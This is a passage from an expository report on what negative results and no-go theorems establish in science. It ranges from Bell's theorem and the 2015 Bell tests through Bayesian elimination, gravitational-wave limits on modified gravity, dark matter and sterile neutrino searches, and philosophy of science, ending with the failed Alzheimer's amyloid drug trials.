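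The timing is good evidence that the book did not start the decline, but it doesn't show that Minsky and Papert had little influence. Their results had circulated for several years before publication, so they may have contributed to the earlier departures. It is hard to separate these effects using interviews from two decades later. But the theorems did not apply to deep networks, so they could not justify giving up on those networks in 1970.

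### Bell's theorem

Bell noticed that in Bohm's theory, a measurement in one place could instantly affect a particle far away. In 1964 he proved that every hidden-variable theory must have this feature if it is to match quantum mechanics. The simplest version of his theorem is a 1969 inequality that physicists call CHSH, after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt.

A source sends one particle to Alice and another to Bob, who are far apart. Alice chooses between two measurements, with results A₀ and A₁, and Bob between two others, with results B₀ and B₁. Every result is +1 or −1. Suppose first that hidden variables fix all four results in advance, and that Bob's choice of measurement cannot affect Alice's result or the other way round. Then consider

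A₀B₀ + A₀B₁ + A₁B₀ − A₁B₁ = A₀(B₀ + B₁) + A₁(B₀ − B₁).

If B₀ and B₁ are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, the first is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. Either way, the expression is 2 or −2, so its average S cannot exceed 2. The same limit holds if the hidden variables fix only the probabilities of the results.

Alice and Bob can make only one pair of measurements on each pair of particles, so they have to estimate the four averages from different runs. The derivation therefore also assumes that their choices of measurement are independent of the hidden variables. Otherwise, the particles in the A₀B₀ runs might differ systematically from those in the A₁B₁ runs.

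Quantum mechanics allows pairs of particles for which the average product of two spin measurements is −cos θ, where θ is the angle between Alice's direction and Bob's. In *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem*, Del Santo and Gisin (2026) choose directions 135° apart for the first three pairs of measurements and 45° apart for the last. The first three averages are then about 0.71 each, and the last is about −0.71. Adding the first three and subtracting the last gives S = 2√2 ≈ 2.83.

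A trial counts as a success if Alice and Bob get equal results for one of the first three pairs or unequal results for the last. In a local theory, fixed results can satisfy at most three of these four requirements, so the success rate is at most 75%. Quantum mechanics predicts a rate of 85%.

The choice of angles matters. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, describes a local model from Bell's 1964 paper in which both particles carry the same random arrow. Alice gets +1 if the arrow is within 90° of her measurement direction and −1 otherwise, and Bob follows the same rule for his direction with the signs reversed. The model matches quantum mechanics exactly when their directions are 0°, 90° or 180° apart. At the angles above, its averages are ±0.5 and S is exactly 2.

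### The tests of 2015

Experiments from the 1970s onwards found values of S above 2, but sceptics could still point to loopholes. If the two stations were too close together, a signal no faster than light might pass between them during a measurement. If the detectors missed many particles, the ones they caught might be an unrepresentative sample. In 2015 three groups each closed both loopholes in a single experiment.

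| Place | Particles | Distance between stations | Chance of a result at least this extreme under a local theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delft | Electrons in diamond | 1.3 km | At most 0.039 |
| Vienna | Photons | 58 m | At most 3.7 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Boulder, Colorado | Photons | 185 m | At most 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

The Delft group measured S = 2.42, with an uncertainty of 0.20, from 245 trials that took 220 hours. This is weak evidence by itself, since a local theory could give such a result about once in 26 attempts. The photon experiments collected far more data. They used a related inequality, so they did not report S. Together, the three results are very unlikely to be due to chance. Clauser, Alain Aspect and Anton Zeilinger, who led the Vienna group, shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics for their work on such experiments.

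Bell's theorem has held up better than von Neumann's partly because Bell claimed less. He excluded only local theories, so Bohm's nonlocal theory remained possible. He also derived a limit that experimenters could test, so the case against local theories does not depend on quantum mechanics being correct.

### Which premises remain in dispute

Anyone who accepts the experiments has to give up at least one premise, and physicists disagree about which. Supporters of Bohm's theory give up locality. An experiment with stations 18 km apart found that if hidden signals with a finite speed explain the results, they must travel at least 10,000 times as fast as light. Del Santo and Gisin also describe a theorem that rules out any finite speed, unless people could use the signals to send messages faster than light. The theorem involves four observers and an inequality with a limit of 7. Quantum mechanics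 predicts a value of about 7.2, but nobody has done the experiment yet.

Others question whether the choice of measurement is independent of the hidden variables. A common cause in the distant past might have fixed both the particles' properties and Alice's and Bob's choices. Such a theory could reproduce any results, and no experiment can completely exclude it. But the dependence would have to be extensive. Del Santo and Gisin note that even if the independence assumption is weakened almost completely, there are still quantum predictions that no local theory can match. Supporters of the many-worlds interpretation reject a further premise, that each measurement has only one result.

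Laudisa (2013), in *Against the 'No-Go' Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics*, argues that we can't escape Bell's theorem by keeping locality and giving up realism, the idea that particles have definite properties before anyone measures them. Many physicists suggest this option when they say that Bell refuted "local realism", a phrase Del Santo and Gisin also consider misleading. When Alice and Bob measure along the same direction, they always get opposite results. If nothing Alice does can affect Bob's particle, the two results must have been settled at the source, so definite properties follow from locality and needn't be assumed separately. In the more general version, where hidden variables fix only probabilities, the proof doesn't need definite properties. Laudisa's argument seems right for the CHSH inequality, where the derivation uses only locality and free choice, provided that each measurement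 has a single result.

### Do no-go theorems postpone the real work?

Laudisa accepts Bell's theorem but objects that physicists have since built an industry of proving what cannot exist in the quantum world, which lets them "avoid or postpone" the harder job of saying what does exist. His best example is Roger Colbeck and Renato Renner's 2011 theorem that no additional information could improve the predictions of quantum mechanics. They assumed that anyone could access this information at any time, and that it would not depend on when or where they did so. In Bohm's theory, which Laudisa regards as the only serious candidate, the additional information is the positions of the particles. These are only partly accessible, so the theorem does not apply to Bohm's theory.

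Oldofredi (2019), in *No-Go Theorems and the Foundations of Quantum Physics*, supports Laudisa's method but defends another of the theorems he attacks. Nicolas Gisin proved in 2011 that no deterministic hidden-variable theory can match quantum mechanics if its description of each result must be the same for all observers, including those who disagree about which measurement came first. Laudisa objects that the theorem is too abstract for us to learn anything from it about Bohm's theory. Oldofredi answers that the generality is a strength, because it shows that any such theory may need substantial changes to fit with relativity.

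Dardashti replies to Laudisa that a no-go theorem's value depends on why someone is interested in hidden variables. Laudisa wants them for a clear picture of the world, so a theorem that rules out some of them is of little use to him. Other people want to know whether ordinary probability theory can describe quantum experiments. The violation of Bell's inequality answers that question directly, because it means that no single probability distribution covers the results of all four measurements.

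Cuffaro's argument also bears on the charge, though he was not writing about Laudisa. He points out that Bell's inequality rules out a local explanation only if we first agree which explanations are too far-fetched to count. Alice and Bob must bring their results together to compare them, and by then an ordinary signal could have passed between the stations and altered the records. This is absurd as a theory of nature, but an engineer who wants to imitate quantum results with classical machines can build a system that works this way.

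In 2003 Ben Toner and Dave Bacon showed that the engineer would need only one bit of communication. Alice's and Bob's machines share two random directions, p and q. Alice's machine outputs −1 if her measurement direction is within 90° of p and +1 if it isn't. It then sends Bob's machine one bit indicating whether p and q lie on the same side of the plane perpendicular to her direction. If they do, Bob's machine adds p and q, and if not, it subtracts q from p. It outputs +1 if the resulting arrow is within 90° of Bob's direction and −1 otherwise. This reproduces the quantum predictions for every pair of directions.

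Cuffaro imagines a man who claims that a sealed box is a quantum computer. If a classical machine could produce the same output with a few extra bits, the output does not support his claim. If it would need exponentially many extra bits, we have good reason to believe him. A no-go theorem used this way helps with a practical task, and we don't have to settle what exists in the quantum world first. Del Santo and Gisin mention that researchers have already developed a similar use, certifying that a device is quantum from its measured correlations alone.

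Bell's career partly supports Laudisa's view, since Bell arrived at his theorem by studying a theory that Bohm had worked out in detail. But it is hard to argue that the theorem postponed constructive work, because quantum cryptography and much of quantum information science grew out of the research that followed it.

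## Ruling out hypotheses by experiment

The Bell tests of 2015 excluded all local theories at once, because Bell had already derived a limit that every such theory obeys. Experimenters seldom have a theorem like that. They usually start with a few rival hypotheses and rule them out one or two at a time, so what they learn depends on whether the correct hypothesis was among those they started with.

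### Strong inference

Some sciences advance much faster than others, and Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, put this down to method. Platt, a biophysicist at the University of Chicago, recommended a cycle:

1. Write down several rival hypotheses.
2. Design an experiment whose possible results would each exclude at least one of them.
3. Carry it out carefully enough to get a clear result.
4. Divide the surviving hypotheses into more specific ones and start again.

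Platt compared this to the tables that chemistry students use to identify an unknown sample. The student adds a reagent, then chooses the next one based on whether a red solid forms. Ten yes-or-no experiments that each halve the list can pick out one hypothesis from 1,024. Platt wrote, "Any conclusion that is not an exclusion is insecure and must be rechecked."

*Science* reprinted the article a year later, and it still circulates among science departments, according to Fudge, in *Fifty years of J. R. Platt's strong inference*. Critics have challenged its account of how science succeeded. Platt's main examples were molecular biology and high-energy physics, but O'Donohue and Buchanan (2001), in *The Weakness of Strong Inference*, object that he never established that the more successful sciences worked this way. *Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?* notes that other critics accused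 him of idealising certain fields. Some famous successes don't fit his account. Wilhelm Röntgen was not choosing between hypotheses about X-rays when he discovered them in 1895, and the astronomers who found in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is speeding up had set out to measure how fast it was slowing down.

Platt's method may not be the best one even for a single problem. McDonald (1992), in *Is strong inference really superior to simple inference?*, reviews an experiment in which people who ran strong tests were much less likely to get near the truth than those who ran simple tests of one false hypothesis. One laboratory task is weak evidence about whole sciences, but it does count against the claim that Platt's method always works better.

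The chemistry student also has a sample that is sure to contain something in the table. Most researchers lack this advantage because, as O'Donohue and Buchanan point out, scientists cannot write a complete list of alternative hypotheses.

### The catch-all hypothesis

Bayes's theorem shows what elimination achieves when the list may be incomplete. After a result E, the probability of hypothesis Hᵢ is

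P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) P(E | Hᵢ) / Σⱼ P(Hⱼ) P(E | Hⱼ).

Here P(Hᵢ) is the probability of Hᵢ before the experiment, and P(E | Hᵢ) is the probability of getting E if Hᵢ is true. The sum runs over all the hypotheses. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so we include a catch-all hypothesis that the truth is something nobody has yet proposed.

Suppose hypotheses A, B and C each start with probability 0.3 and the catch-all with 0.1. An experiment gives a result that is impossible under A or B and equally likely under C and the catch-all. A second experiment then rules out C.

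| Hypothesis | At the start | After A and B are out | After C is out too |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Catch-all | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 |

After the first experiment, C has a probability of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75, which looks like great progress. After the second, the researchers have eliminated every hypothesis they thought of and know only that the truth isn't A, B or C.

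C was three times as probable as the catch-all at the start, and it still is after A and B are eliminated, because eliminating named rivals never changes that ratio. The ratio rises only if C predicts results that would otherwise be surprising. If C gave the first result a probability of 0.9 and the catch-all gave it 0.3, C's probability would rise to 0.9 instead of 0.75. But the 0.3 is a guess, because the catch-all is not a theory and nobody can calculate what it predicts.

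Real experiments seldom make a hypothesis impossible. If the first result is only 20 times less likely under A and B than under C and the catch-all, A and B each keep a probability of about 0.035. If the second result is then 20 times less likely under C than under A, B or the catch-all, the chance that one of the original three is right is still 31%.

### Timing light against gravity

On 17 August 2017, detectors in the United States and Italy picked up gravitational waves, ripples in spacetime, from two neutron stars that collided about 130 million light years away. A satellite recorded a burst of gamma rays, a form of light, 1.7 seconds later. Physicists call the event GW170817.

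In Einstein's general relativity, gravitational waves travel exactly as fast as light. Some theorists had tried to explain the accelerating expansion of the universe by adding a field that fills space and modifies gravity. According to *Compact astrophysical objects in modified gravity* (2018), the field should change the speed of gravitational waves in most such theories, much as a transparent material slows light. If the speeds had differed by 1%, gravitational waves and light from the same event would have arrived more than a million years apart.

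The journey took about 4 × 10¹⁵ seconds, so if the waves and the gamma rays set off together, a gap of 1.7 seconds means their speeds differ by 4 parts in 10¹⁶. But nobody knows whether they did. If the gamma rays left ten seconds later, they gained about eight seconds on the way, and the speeds differ by 2 parts in 10¹⁵. Published limits vary for reasons like this. *Testing and Emulating Modified Gravity on Cosmological Scales* (2020) gives 5 parts in 10¹⁶, while Creminelli and Vernizzi (2017), in *Dark Energy after GW170817 and GRB170817A*, allow a few parts in 10¹⁵. The excluded theories predicted far larger differences, so the choice of limit hardly matters for them.

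The main theories ruled out were in the Horndeski family, the broadest class of theories with one extra field whose equations contain no derivatives beyond the second. A theorist specifies a Horndeski theory by choosing four functions. Two of them don't affect the speed of gravitational waves. Barring an exact cancellation, one of the other two can now depend on the field's value but not on its rate of change, and the last has to drop out of the equations.

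Many models survived the measurement. It could not have ruled out quintessence, in which the extra field drives the acceleration without altering gravity. *Dark energy in Horndeski theories after GW170817* (Kase and Tsujikawa, 2018) sorts the remaining Horndeski models into four classes that astronomers could tell apart by how galaxies cluster. *Dynamical systems applied to cosmology* (2017) explains that a wider "beyond Horndeski" family also survived, because its extra terms bring more free parameters. However, *Horndeski theory and beyond* (2019) reports that the measurement eliminated cubic DHOST, an entire subfamily of still more general theories.

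"Excluded" also has a narrow meaning here. It applies to theories in which the extra field causes the acceleration. A field that varies only near stars might not have affected the waves on their way to Earth. The signals crossed only the nearby universe, so *Dark energy scenario consistent with GW170817 in theories beyond Horndeski gravity* (2018) applies the limit only to the recent past. General relativity had predicted equal speeds in advance, and this gives it an advantage over the catch-all that it could not have gained from the elimination of its rivals alone.

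### Looking for dark matter in liquid xenon

Galaxies hold together as if they contained far more matter than astronomers can see. One long-standing explanation is that the unseen matter consists of weakly interacting massive particles (WIMPs), which would occasionally collide with an atomic nucleus. The LUX-ZEPLIN experiment (LZ) looks for such collisions in seven tonnes of liquid xenon, nearly a mile underground in South Dakota.

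A nucleus that recoils from a collision gives off a flash of light and knocks electrons loose. An electric field pulls the electrons up to the surface of the liquid, where they produce a second flash. The delay between the flashes gives the depth of the collision, and the pattern of light on the upper sensors gives its horizontal position. Surrounding detectors help identify neutrons and gamma rays, which can produce signals like a WIMP's.

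In December 2025 the collaboration published *Searches for Light Dark Matter and Evidence of Coherent Elastic Neutrino-Nucleus Scattering* (Akerib, Al Musalhi et al., 2025), which reports a search for light WIMPs, with masses of 3 to 9 GeV (a proton's mass is about 0.94 GeV). The search used 417 days of data, equivalent to watching 5.7 tonnes of xenon for a year. To guard against bias, the researchers had mixed an unknown number of fake signals into the data. One fake signal passed all the tests, and they learned which it was only after they had finalized the analysis.

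The researchers found 19 real events. Without any dark matter, they had expected about 27, give or take about eight: 20.6 from neutrinos produced in the Sun, 6.6 from unrelated flashes that happened to coincide, and almost none from neutrons. The best fit included no events from WIMPs of 9 GeV and half an event from WIMPs of 3 GeV. The same data gave 4.5-sigma evidence that solar neutrinos were hitting xenon nuclei, which means that the other backgrounds would imitate such a signal only about three times in a million. Since the detector can pick up faint signals of this kind, a lack of sensitivity does not explain the absence of WIMPs.

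For heavier particles, from around 10 to several thousand GeV, *Return of the CHAMPs* (2026) summarises LZ's limits on how readily a WIMP hits a proton or neutron. The allowed cross-section, or effective target area, is at most 10⁻⁴⁸ to 10⁻⁴⁶ square centimetres, depending on the mass. WIMPs that interact more weakly remain possible, as do dark matter candidates that hardly interact with nuclei at all. Future searches for light WIMPs will be harder, because solar neutrinos produce nearly the same recoils as a 5.5 GeV WIMP and no shield can stop the neutrinos.

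In September 2026 LZ physicists announced that they had extended an earlier search to higher energies and found one recoil they could not explain, of 248 keV, recorded on 16 June 2023. The Science and Technology Facilities Council's *UK-led analysis behind intriguing dark matter results* (2026) gives its significance as 2.6 sigma, or roughly a 0.5% chance that known backgrounds would produce it. Particle physicists require 5 sigma for a discovery, and LZ did not claim one. The Brighter Side of News' *LUX-ZEPLIN detector makes surprising discovery in search for dark matter* (2026) reports that the team checked for radioactive decays, stray neutrons and effects from a calibration source removed 25 minutes earlier. The simplest WIMPs fit the result badly because they would produce many more recoils at low energies, where LZ had found no excess.

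### A fourth neutrino

Neutrinos come in three known types, or flavours, called electron, muon and tau. A neutrino that starts as one flavour can later turn up as another. With a single mass difference, the probability that a muon neutrino becomes an electron neutrino is

P = sin²(2θ) × sin²(1.27 Δm² L/E),

where θ measures how strongly the flavours mix, Δm² is the difference between two squared masses (in squared electronvolts), L is the distance travelled in kilometres and E is the energy in GeV.

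The MicroBooNE detector at Fermilab is 468.5 metres from the source of one neutrino beam. For a neutrino of 0.6 GeV and the larger of the two known mass differences, the second factor is only about six in a million, so hardly any neutrinos should change flavour over that distance. Yet two earlier experiments, LSND and MiniBooNE, found signs of too many electron neutrinos at short range (antineutrinos in LSND's case). A fourth neutrino with Δm² = 1.2 would raise the factor to 0.86 and could explain the excess. It would have to be "sterile", meaning that it does not interact through the weak force, because measurements of another particle, the Z boson, allow only three light neutrinos that do.

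Abratenko, Andrade Aldana and colleagues (2022) had already used MicroBooNE with one beam to exclude part of this hypothesis in *First constraints on light sterile neutrino oscillations from combined appearance and disappearance*. But if a sterile neutrino exists, some electron neutrinos turn sterile while some muon neutrinos turn into electron neutrinos, and the two effects can cancel in a single beam.

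The solution was a second beam with a different mixture. Electron neutrinos make up 0.57% of one beam and 4.6% of the other. Suppose, for simplicity, that 35% of the electron neutrinos vanish in each beam and 0.2% of the muon neutrinos turn into electron neutrinos. In a million neutrinos from the first beam, about 2,000 electron neutrinos disappear and about 2,000 appear, so nobody would notice. In a million from the second beam, about 16,000 disappear and 1,900 appear, so the number of electron neutrinos falls by nearly a third.

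In December 2025 the MicroBooNE Collaboration (2025), in *Search for Light Sterile Neutrinos With Two Neutrino Beams at MicroBooNE*, reported these numbers of candidate electron neutrinos:

| Beam | Particle tracks | Predicted with three flavours | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57% electron neutrinos | Fully inside the detector | 400 | 338 |
| 0.57% electron neutrinos | Partly outside | 229 | 219 |
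| 4.6% electron neutrinos | Fully inside | 1,526 | 1,490 |
| 4.6% electron neutrinos | Partly outside | 808 | 824 |

Neither beam showed the expected change, and adding a fourth neutrino barely improved the fit. At 95% confidence, the collaboration excluded all the combinations of mass and mixing that LSND's data had allowed and the vast majority of those allowed by MiniBooNE's. The limit was stronger than expected, partly because the shortfall in the first row is harder to reconcile with extra electron neutrinos, so some of that strength may be due to chance.

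The anomalies remain unexplained. MicroBooNE ruled out a single light sterile neutrino as the explanation of the LSND and MiniBooNE results, but it ruled out only part of the parameter range in which such a neutrino could explain a separate shortage of electron neutrinos in gallium experiments. Several sterile neutrinos, neutrinos that decay, or new particles linked to dark matter might still account for the older LSND and MiniBooNE results. Two more detectors on the same beam will test some of these ideas.

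### Blaming an assumption, or retreating

An experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation, because the prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions about instruments, backgrounds and everything else that could affect the result. If the prediction fails, either the hypothesis or one of those assumptions is false, and we can't tell which by logic alone. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis, and O'Donohue and Buchanan fault Platt for ignoring it.

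Sometimes a prediction fails because an accompanying assumption is wrong, not the hypothesis being tested. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's law of gravity predicted, Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where he had calculated. Mercury's orbit also turns faster than Newton's law predicts, by 43 arcseconds a century. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, but no such planet exists. Defenders of a hypothesis can keep blaming other assumptions for decades, as some did after failed trials of Alzheimer's drugs by arguing that treatment had begun too late.

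When a difference between two experiments could explain a null result, experimenters can repeat the test without that difference. Since the 1990s, the DAMA experiment in Italy has reported a signal in sodium iodide crystals that rises and falls each year, as it might if the Earth were moving through a cloud of dark matter. Far more sensitive xenon detectors saw no dark matter, but the particles might interact differently with sodium or iodine, so other groups built detectors from sodium iodide. *Hunting dark matter* (2026), a review of such searches, cites strong constraints on DAMA's results from one of these detectors, COSINE-100.

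The conclusion drawn from GW170817 also depends on an auxiliary assumption, that the excluded theories apply at the frequencies of the detected waves. Those frequencies were around 100 cycles per second, whereas the theories describe gravity across billions of light years. Creminelli and Vernizzi argue that 100 cycles per second is low enough for the theories to apply. They dismiss an earlier limit of similar precision, which physicists had inferred from cosmic rays, because it concerns waves of far higher energy. In 2018 Claudia de Rham and Scott Melville replied that 100 cycles per second may be too high for many of the theories. Gravitational waves could then travel at the speed of light at that frequency but at a different speed at lower ones. LISA, a planned space detector, should be able to check some of those lower frequencies.

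Supporters of a flexible hypothesis can also move its predictions into whatever range experiments have not reached. One LZ physicist told Berkeley Lab (2025) that the latest detector is over three million times more sensitive than those in use when the physicist's career began, and the WIMP hypothesis has still not been ruled out. By Bayes's theorem, however, excluding part of the range makes the hypothesis less probable. Suppose WIMPs and a rival that predicts no signal each start at 0.5, and the WIMP hypothesis spreads its probability evenly over ten ranges of interaction strength. Excluding the six strongest ranges leaves WIMPs with 0.2 against the rival's 0.5, so the probability of WIMPs falls to 0.29. The size of the fall depends on how the probability was spread, which physicists have to judge for themselves. It would be much smaller for a supporter who had put most of the probability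 on the weakest interactions.

Within weeks of the LZ event, theorists retreated from one popular explanation, that a Higgsino, a particle predicted by supersymmetry, had struck the xenon and turned into a slightly heavier partner. Lee and Randall (2026), in *A Warped Extra Dimensional Candidate for the LZ 248 keV Event*, consider the standard version "essentially excluded". The Sun would capture such particles, and their annihilation would produce more neutrinos than IceCube, a detector at the South Pole, has observed. They would also have produced recoils at higher energies, where LZ saw none. Lee and Randall then proposed a related particle, in a theory with an extra dimension, that can avoid these problems. This may be correct, but a model's fit to the data is weaker evidence when theorists adjusted the model after seeing them.

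### Alternatives nobody has thought of

No one in Le Verrier's day could have listed the right explanation of Mercury's orbit. It came in 1915 with general relativity, in which gravity is the curvature of spacetime. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that this is normal, and that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they had while failing to conceive of a later one that their evidence supported just as well. Charles Darwin, for example, suggested that every part of the body sheds particles that carry its traits to the offspring. On Stanford's account, it never occurred to Darwin that parents and children might resemble each other because both develop from the same hereditary material.

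If past scientists regularly missed the right answer, present ones may be missing it too. Some philosophers think this adds nothing to the older argument that most past theories turned out to be false. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record*, disagrees and holds that unconceived alternatives reveal something deep about science. Stanford's point matters more for elimination than the older argument does, because a record of unconceived theories is a reason to give the catch-all a larger share of the probability from the start, while a list of discarded theories shows only that scientists make mistakes.

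Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, offer a way to reduce that share. They argue that if scientists search hard for an alternative to a theory and find none, the failure is some evidence for the theory. We don't know how many acceptable alternatives exist, but the fewer there are, the more likely the search is to fail and the theory to be right.

Suppose a theory is equally likely to have no alternatives or four. It is certainly right if there are none and has a one-in-five chance of being right if there are four, so its probability is 0.6. Suppose also that a search for alternatives always fails if there are none and has a 40% chance of failing if there are four. A failed search then raises the probability that there are no alternatives from 0.5 to 0.71, and the probability that the theory is right from 0.6 to 0.77.

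How much we learn from the failure depends on how good scientists are at finding alternatives. If the problem were so hard that a search for the four alternatives had a 95% chance of failing, the theory's probability would rise only from 0.60 to 0.61. Stanford's history suggests that alternatives are often this hard to find. Dawid and colleagues include difficulty in their model but assume it is independent of the number of alternatives. In *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, Herzberg (2014) questions that assumption and proves a more general version of their theorem.

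Other critics focus on the starting probabilities. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument* objects that the proof cannot persuade an empiricist who doesn't already accept that a theory can gain support without observations. For instance, someone certain that there are infinitely many alternatives will learn nothing from a failed search for one. Tushar Menon argues that the effect is significant only if we choose implausible probabilities for the number of alternatives. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the required probabilities are reasonable in a successful research field. The field's record matters because scientists whose earlier theories passed unexpected tests have some reason to think they aren't overlooking many alternatives.

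The argument doesn't support any account of the LZ event, because alternatives were easy to find. Chattaraj, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Elastic Neutrino Scattering Account for the LZ230616 Event?*, ruled out every version they considered of the explanation that a neutrino had bounced off a nucleus. Elahi and Schwaller (2026), in *A Vector-Like Lepton Interpretation of the High-Energy Nuclear Recoil Candidate in LUX-ZEPLIN*, proposed a particle whose interaction depends on the spin of the nucleus. The bibliography of *A Narrow Neutrino Window for the LZ Event* (2026), from the same month, also lists papers that try to explain this single recoil with Higgsinos, dark photons, "seasonal" dark matter or atmospheric neutrinos.

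## How to tell a maturing field from a stalled one

Supporters of the WIMP can call decades of null results progress because each result narrows the search, while sceptics can call them a dead end. The philosophers of science Imre Lakatos and Larry Laudan proposed general ways to settle such disputes. Both accounts have implications for negative results, although neither philosopher was mainly concerned with them.

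### Programmes and problems

Lakatos judged whole research programmes rather than single theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that a programme has a *hard core* of claims that its members refuse to give up, and a *protective belt* of auxiliary assumptions. When a prediction fails, the members keep the core and change the belt. Lakatos saw nothing wrong with this, since he thought all theories "are born refuted and die refuted".

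Lakatos judged a research programme by what its revisions lead to. A programme is *progressive* if each new version predicts something that earlier versions and rival programmes did not, and some of these predictions come true. It is *degenerating* if the new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions fail. Le Verrier twice revised the assumptions used alongside Newton's theory by proposing an unseen planet, but only Neptune was found. Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism. It had predicted that workers would become poorer and that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society. Neither happened, and Marxists explained these failures only afterwards.

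By this standard, a long run of negative results counts against a programme only if the explanations for the failures never lead to a successful prediction. But Lakatos also held that a degenerating programme can recover, so researchers can't use his account to decide when to leave. Paul Feyerabend objected that if it is reasonable to wait for a recovery, it is always reasonable to wait a little longer.

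Laudan's 1977 book *Progress and Its Problems* measured scientific progress by counting problems instead of novel predictions. According to *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, a theory gains credit for the empirical problems it solves and loses credit for the anomalies and conceptual problems it creates, and important problems count for more. In this scheme, science progresses when the balance improves.

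An impossibility proof can raise this score by solving a problem, as Wantzel did when he proved that ruler and compass cannot double a cube. An unexplained failure only adds an anomaly. Laudan also thought that an unsolved problem counts for little until some theory solves it, so a run of failures does limited damage while every rival is failing too. The score's weakness is that two people can weight the same record differently. In *Philosophy of Progress*, Laudan replied to philosophical critics that if the account describes scientists' decisions reasonably well, a conflict with someone's theory of knowledge is a problem for that theory.

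### Four questions

Lakatos and Laudan both hold that the value of a failure depends largely on what researchers achieve afterwards. The following four questions, which draw on both accounts, make that easier to check. The combination is this report's own, and nobody has tested it on a sample of fields.

1. *Is the excluded region stated precisely?* Otherwise nobody can tell whether the next proposal falls inside it.
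2. *Do critics accept the exclusion?* The critics who matter most are those who wanted the approach to work, because they have the strongest motive to look for a flaw.
3. *Did effort move?* If researchers accept an exclusion but carry on as before, it has taught them little.
4. *Did positive results follow outside that region?* These are Lakatos's successful predictions and Laudan's solved problems.

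Arrow's theorem does well on all four tests, since theorists agree on what it excludes and have found usable voting rules by relaxing its premises. The barriers to proving P ≠ NP do well on the first three, and Williams's circuit theorem is a modest success on the fourth. Dark matter searches have produced precise limits that most physicists accept, but no confirmed detection.

The third question is misleading without the first. For example, many researchers had stopped working on neural networks by the early 1970s, although the theorems in *Perceptrons* did not cover deep networks. Researchers can also move to other approaches because funding or fashion has changed.

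### Drugs against amyloid

Alzheimer's research is a harder case. The brains of people with the disease contain plaques of a protein fragment called amyloid-beta. Since the early 1990s, the leading explanation has been that amyloid build-up starts the damage that leads to dementia. Rare mutations that increase amyloid production cause the disease in middle age, which is good evidence that amyloid can start it. If amyloid does start the disease, a drug that prevents or removes it should slow the disease.

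Cummings, Morstorf and Zhong (2014), in *Alzheimer's disease drug-development pipeline*, counted 413 trials of 244 Alzheimer's compounds on a US government register from 2002 to 2012. One of the compounds was approved. Excluding 14 compounds still in Phase 3 (the large final trials), they put the success rate at 0.4%, compared with 19% for cancer drugs.

The 99.6% failure rate covers every kind of Alzheimer's drug, and the one success, memantine, only treats symptoms. The rate also counts compounds still in earlier trials as failures. No drug meant to slow the disease itself succeeded. Cummings and colleagues write of 221 such drugs, but their table shows that 221 is the number of trials. Elsewhere they count 146 compounds, 70 of them aimed at amyloid.

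Supporters of the amyloid hypothesis could blame each failure on something else:

- *Dose.* Bapineuzumab, an antibody against amyloid, failed in two large trials published in 2014. It could cause swelling in the brain, so the researchers had dropped the highest dose, and the lower doses removed little plaque.
- *Target.* Another antibody, solanezumab, binds loose amyloid rather than plaques. Semagacestat blocked an enzyme that helps to make amyloid but also processes other proteins, and patients who took it got worse.
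- *Timing.* Most participants already had dementia. Cummings and colleagues mention the suggestion that amyloid drugs might work better before other processes take over and nerve cells begin to die.

Some participants turned out to have no plaques, so a drug against amyloid could hardly have helped them. Each explanation was reasonable, but there were so many that no single trial could provide much evidence against the hypothesis.

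Later trials tested some of these explanations. Verubecestat, which blocks a different enzyme, cut amyloid production by more than half in people with early symptoms, but researchers reported in 2019 that they had done slightly worse than people on a placebo. In 2023, researchers announced that solanezumab had also failed in people who had plaques but no symptoms. Supporters could still argue that the drug had the wrong target, because it does not clear plaques.

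Lecanemab clears amyloid plaques from the brain. Its main trial, published in January 2023, followed 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's disease for 18 months. Doctors rated their memory and daily functioning on an 18-point scale on which higher scores are worse. The average score rose by 1.66 points on the placebo and 1.21 on lecanemab, so decline was 27% slower with the drug. This was the kind of success Lakatos asked for, because researchers in the amyloid programme had predicted that clearing plaques early would help, while anyone who regarded plaques as a harmless by-product would have expected no effect.

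However, the benefit was small. The difference was 0.45 points, and some clinicians think a patient or doctor would notice only a change of about one point. About one in eight people on lecanemab had brain swelling, usually without symptoms, which may have let some of them know they were not on the placebo. *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine*, from August 2026, acknowledges that lecanemab and a similar drug, donanemab, modestly slow decline in carefully selected early-stage patients over a limited period, but stresses that neither stops or reverses the disease. It puts the success rate of amyloid drugs at effectively zero if success means lasting benefit.

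The 2026 paper also cites a count of two successes and 98 failures since 2003. One success is aducanumab, which US regulators approved in 2021 because it removed plaque, although only one of its two main trials had found a benefit. Its maker abandoned it in 2024. The success rate is therefore 2% or zero, depending on whether approval counts as success.

### What the failed trials excluded

A failed trial rules out benefits above a certain size, for one drug, at one dose, in one kind of patient. That size depends on the number of participants, because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of that number. The lecanemab trial had a 95% margin of error of about 0.22 points. In Cummings and colleagues' data, Phase 2 trials of immunotherapies, the class that includes lecanemab, had an average of 102 participants. A trial of that size, with the same scale and similar patients, would have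 a margin of about 0.9 points. It would show a statistically significant benefit for a drug exactly as good as lecanemab only about one time in six.

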